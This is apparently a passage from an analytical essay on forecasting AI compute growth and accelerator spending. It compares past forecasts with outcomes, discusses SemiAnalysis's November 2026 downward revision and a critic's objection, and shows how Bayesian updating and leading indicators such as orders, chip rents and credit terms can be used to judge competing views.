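They were right about that rate. The trend implied a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2023. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so at an assumed $2 an hour that run would have cost about $14 billion. Two more years at the same rate would have raised the cost to about $1.8 trillion.

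Compute kept growing, however, at about fivefold a year instead of elevenfold, and Grok 4 used 25 times as much as GPT-4. On the same assumptions, Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million, well below the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could afford. Part of the growth came from better chips. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch's breakdown for frontier models since 2018: the number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Only the first two add chip-hours, which grew about 2.6-fold a year. If the cost of a run grows at that rate, it will reach $20 billion around the start of 2029. Companies' budgets are now much larger than when Carey chose that limit.

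Lohn and Musser's forecast held up well if read as predicting slower growth, but badly if read as implying that scaling was nearly over. A claim that a trend is "unsustainable" can be scored only once someone specifies when the trend will end and how fast growth will be afterward.

### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known overestimate concerns electricity. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the Internet used 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could take half of the supply within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory rebuilt the estimate from the number of devices and the power each one drew, and concluded that the 8% was about eight times too high. In 2010, by Koomey's later estimate, data centers used about 2% of US electricity. (The 1999 forecast covered much more than data centers, so the two percentages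 are not directly comparable.)

Extrapolations from good data could also be too high. Koomey found that electricity use by US data centers roughly doubled from 2000 to 2005 but grew only about 36% over the next five years, as the recession cut demand and operators ran more software on each server. A forecast of another doubling would have been 47% too high for 2010.

AI adoption also fell short of expectations. Bajarin cites a survey in which chief technology officers expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024, but later surveys of chief information officers found AI in production at 30% of firms that year and 39% in 2025. The choice of survey question affects measured adoption here as much as it did in the Census data. In another 2024 survey, 52% of respondents had at least one AI application running, but only 10% had AI in production at scale.

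| Forecast | Forecast value | Outcome or best estimate | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, 2025 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | −1.84 |
| AI chip sales, 2025 (interpolated) | $73 billion | $196 billion | −0.98 |
| Memory chip sales, 2024 | $130 billion | $165 billion | −0.24 |
| All semiconductor sales, 2025 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | −0.10 |
| All semiconductor sales, 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion | +0.02 |
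| US data-center electricity, 2010 (if it had doubled again) | 2.0 × the 2005 level | 1.36 × the 2005 level | +0.39 |

These cases can't show which forecasting method is best. Bajarin chose to look back after a boom, and people remember the *Forbes* article because it was so wrong. The low forecasts of 2022 and 2023 also missed for the same reason, the rush for chips after ChatGPT, so counting them as separate failures would exaggerate the evidence. The cases do suggest checking the starting level as carefully as the growth rate, since the Epoch projection began too low and the *Forbes* forecast far too high.

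### The lead-time forecast so far

Edelman and Ho argued in 2025 that longer construction times would slow growth, but it is too early to judge whether they were right. They started from $15 billion of compute at OpenAI, growing 2.2-fold a year. By late 2026, about 1.3 years later, that would become $42 billion without extra delays, or about $36 billion if delays accumulate. The 15% difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the starting figure.

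Their base rate looks too low. If OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year, as Epoch estimates, the total is now about $63 billion. But fast growth in spending doesn't refute the argument about lead times, because companies pay before they can use what they buy. In the March 2026 podcast *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dwarkesh Patel calculated that the $600 billion of capital spending then forecast for the four largest technology companies would rent nearly 50 gigawatts of computing for a year. That much capacity was not going to come online in 2026, so he presumed that much of the money was for later years. A proper test would compare when companies ordered capacity with when it opened.

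### The revision of November 2026

Forecasters often have to revise their forecasts long before the outcome is known. On 13 November 2026, SemiAnalysis drastically lowered its forecast of spending on AI accelerators, the chips that do AI computation. The new version of its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, a commercial dataset covering 22 chip vendors and more than 60 buyers, came 11 days after the previous one, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026).

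| Year | Earlier forecast | Growth | New forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about $392 billion | | $392 billion | |
| 2027 | $775 billion | 98% | $627 billion | 60% |
| 2028 | about $1,060 billion | 37% | $758 billion | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1,355 billion | 28% | $796 billion | 5% |
| 2030 | $1,531 billion | 13% | $923 billion | 16% |

东方财富网's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测* (2026) gives the earlier figure for 2030, and its *重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调* (2026) gives the one for 2027, along with $1,040 billion for 2028. The table's figures for 2028 and 2029 follow from the reported cuts and growth rates. The revision lowered forecast average growth in spending over the four years from 41% a year to 24%, but SemiAnalysis still expects spending to more than double.

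#### Lower prices and fewer chips

Spending is the quantity of chips multiplied by their price, so when both fall, spending falls by more than quantity does. SemiAnalysis measures quantity partly by *silicon area*, the total area of the processor dies in the accelerators. It cut its forecast of the area shipped from 2026 to 2030 by 17%. For 2030 alone, it cut forecast area by 15% and forecast spending by 40%, so expected spending per unit of area fell by 29% (0.60 / 0.85 ≈ 0.71). On a logarithmic scale, lower prices account for about two thirds of the cut in spending and lower volume for one third.

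EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Broadcom's revenue from custom chips by 11% solely because cheaper memory lowers their selling price. The forecast number of chips did not change. Nvidia accounts for most of the overall reduction, and its forecast accelerator revenue for 2030 is now 66% lower than before.

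Computing power depends on the chips' performance as well as their silicon area. SemiAnalysis also cut its 2030 forecast of the chips' power demand by 34%, according to 聯合新聞網's *SemiAnalysis下修全球AI伺服器資本支出 台、美供應鏈同步受衝擊*. This exceeds the 15% cut in area because SemiAnalysis now expects future chips to draw less power than it had assumed, which 456X Semi-AI says explains 60% of the reduction in power demand. The computing power added in 2030 falls by about 15% if the new chips are as fast for their size as previously assumed, or by 34% if they do the same work per watt. Both figures are below the 40% cut in spending, and over four years they lower the yearly growth factor of computing power by only about 4% to 10%.

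In the new forecast, silicon area still grows 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows 21% and 5%. Spending per unit of area therefore falls by a third each year, partly because buyers move to cheaper custom chips. A forecaster who took the new spending figures but kept an old estimate of performance per dollar would badly underestimate compute. Earlier forecasters had instead underestimated spending. In July, Bajarin wrote that his firm had modelled chip output well but had been much too conservative about prices.

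#### The reasons and Newman's objection

SemiAnalysis gave three reasons. The leading AI developers added new revenue more slowly in the third quarter, lenders and shareholders became more cautious, and the midterm elections delayed 5.8 gigawatts of US data centers due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It gave the first two more weight. *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (马, 2026) adds that new US export rules could leave more chips for American buyers just as Google and Amazon increase their own supply. SemiAnalysis stressed that it was not predicting a large fall in demand for computing.

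Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, found the timing implausible because SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity behind SpaceX's 2027 expansion plans ten days earlier. "Basically, demand in the past 10 days has been completely nuked?" he asked, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 2027 AI Cash Crunch Will Be ‘Nuts’* (2026). He also questioned a 38% cut in the expected price of Nvidia's Feynman Next chip, from $191,000 to $118,000, and thought plans for 2027 and most of 2028 were already largely settled. Newman owns shares in SpaceX and two smaller cloud companies, according to the same article.

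He is surely right that demand for 2030 did not change so much in ten days, but a forecast can change faster than demand does. Elections were held between the two versions, although SemiAnalysis considers them the least important reason for the change. Revenue growth had been slowing and credit tightening for months, so either the earlier version was already out of date when it appeared, or the revision was too large.

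In both cases, the size of the revision helps show how uncertain the forecast should be. The 2030 figure fell by 0.51 on the logarithmic scale. If a forecaster had given the earlier figure a standard deviation of 0.25, it would have moved two standard deviations in 11 days, with four years still to go. A standard deviation of at least 0.5 seems more realistic for either version. Using 0.5, a 90% interval around the new figure runs from about $400 billion to $2.1 trillion.

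Spending in 2027 will be the first test of the two versions, because they already differ by $148 billion for that year. The research firm DIGITIMES also expects rapid growth. It lowered its forecast of Nvidia's unit sales for 2027 because of the export rules but still expects shipments of all accelerators to grow 65%, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*.

### Updating between two views

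Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on view A / probability of the evidence on view B).

Take the optimist who expects compute to grow threefold a year and the sceptic who expects 1.5-fold, and start with equal odds. A year later, analysts measure growth of 2.5-fold. Suppose the measurement and the year's random variation together have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. The observation is then ln(3/2.5)/0.25, or 0.73 standard deviations, from the optimist's forecast and ln(2.5/1.5)/0.25, or 2.04, from the sceptic's. For bell curves, the ratio of the probabilities is

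e^((2.04² − 0.73²)/2) ≈ 6.2.

Odds of 6.2 to 1 give the optimist a probability of 86%.

That result depends heavily on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same observation raises the optimist's weight only to 61%. It also depends on which views we compare. If we add a third forecaster who expects 2.2-fold growth and start with equal weights, the third ends up with 50% of the weight, the optimist with 43% and the sceptic with 7%.

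Now suppose the sceptic expects threefold growth through 2027 and a slowdown to 1.5-fold from 2028. Both views then assign the same probability to a measurement of 2.5-fold in 2027, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Another good year doesn't favour the optimist, because the sceptic predicted it too. The chip counts of 2028 would settle the matter, but too late for anyone who has to build a power line.

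### Early signs

Forecasters can detect a change in growth sooner by watching indicators that must move before the chip count does. Because construction takes time, a slowdown in 2028 should show up in 2026 and 2027 as fewer construction starts, smaller chip orders, fewer power contracts and stricter loan terms.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the sceptic and the optimist are equally likely to be right. The forecaster gives orders for 2028 delivery a 60% chance of falling during 2027 if the sceptic is right and a 15% chance if the optimist is right. A fall would multiply the odds that the sceptic is right by 4, raising the probability from 50% to 80%. No fall would multiply them by 0.40/0.85, or 0.47, lowering the probability to 32%. The forecaster should write these estimates down before the orders arrive, because almost any news can seem to confirm a favoured view afterwards.

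The signs in November 2026 were mixed. *Nvidia Aktie Prognose* (2026) reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Sees Biggest Fall In 22 Months* (2026) reported that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion, up from $119 billion two quarters before. These commitments are a strong sign of demand in 2027, since Nvidia would lose a lot of money by ordering parts it can't sell, but a weak sign for 2029, because they equal only about ten months of sales at the latest rate.

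Falling rental prices for chips suggested more supply or less demand. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？傳輝達晶片租金暴跌40％* (2026), citing The Information, reported that some multi-year rents had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks and that a buyer had agreed contracts for Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average. At one event for trading computing contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. But the market is opaque, and spot prices had begun to recover slightly. Rents on Nvidia's B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, so a 20% fall would still leave them well above their starting level.

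The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached record highs, according to Reuters. Days earlier, however, investors had ordered more SpaceX debt than was on offer, and the banks enlarged the sale to about $44 billion. Apparently, lenders were still willing to finance Nvidia's newest chips for some large borrowers but charged others far more. This fits SemiAnalysis's view that projects without a big cloud company behind them are most at risk.

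Some contracts are stronger evidence of future growth than others. Anthropic's spending with SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, but Asianet Newsable notes that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. An optimist and a sceptic could both expect a customer to sign such a contract, so it does little to show which of them is right. A contract that requires payment for unused capacity is better evidence, and so is a data center whose foundations have been laid.

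Delays also need careful interpretation, because some reveal little about long-term demand. The cloud company Iren had its funding in place, but a customer's design change and suppliers' schedules moved a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027. This kind of delay lowers capacity for a quarter and is almost no evidence about demand in 2028. A developer that stops ordering transformers is a much clearer sign that demand may weaken.

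Several signs can also reflect the same event. Bond yields, default insurance and share prices all depend on investors' mood. Multiplying the odds by 4 for each would count one piece of news three times and turn even odds into 64 to 1. It is safer to treat the financial signs as a single observation and give more weight to signs from elsewhere, such as construction starts and power contracts.
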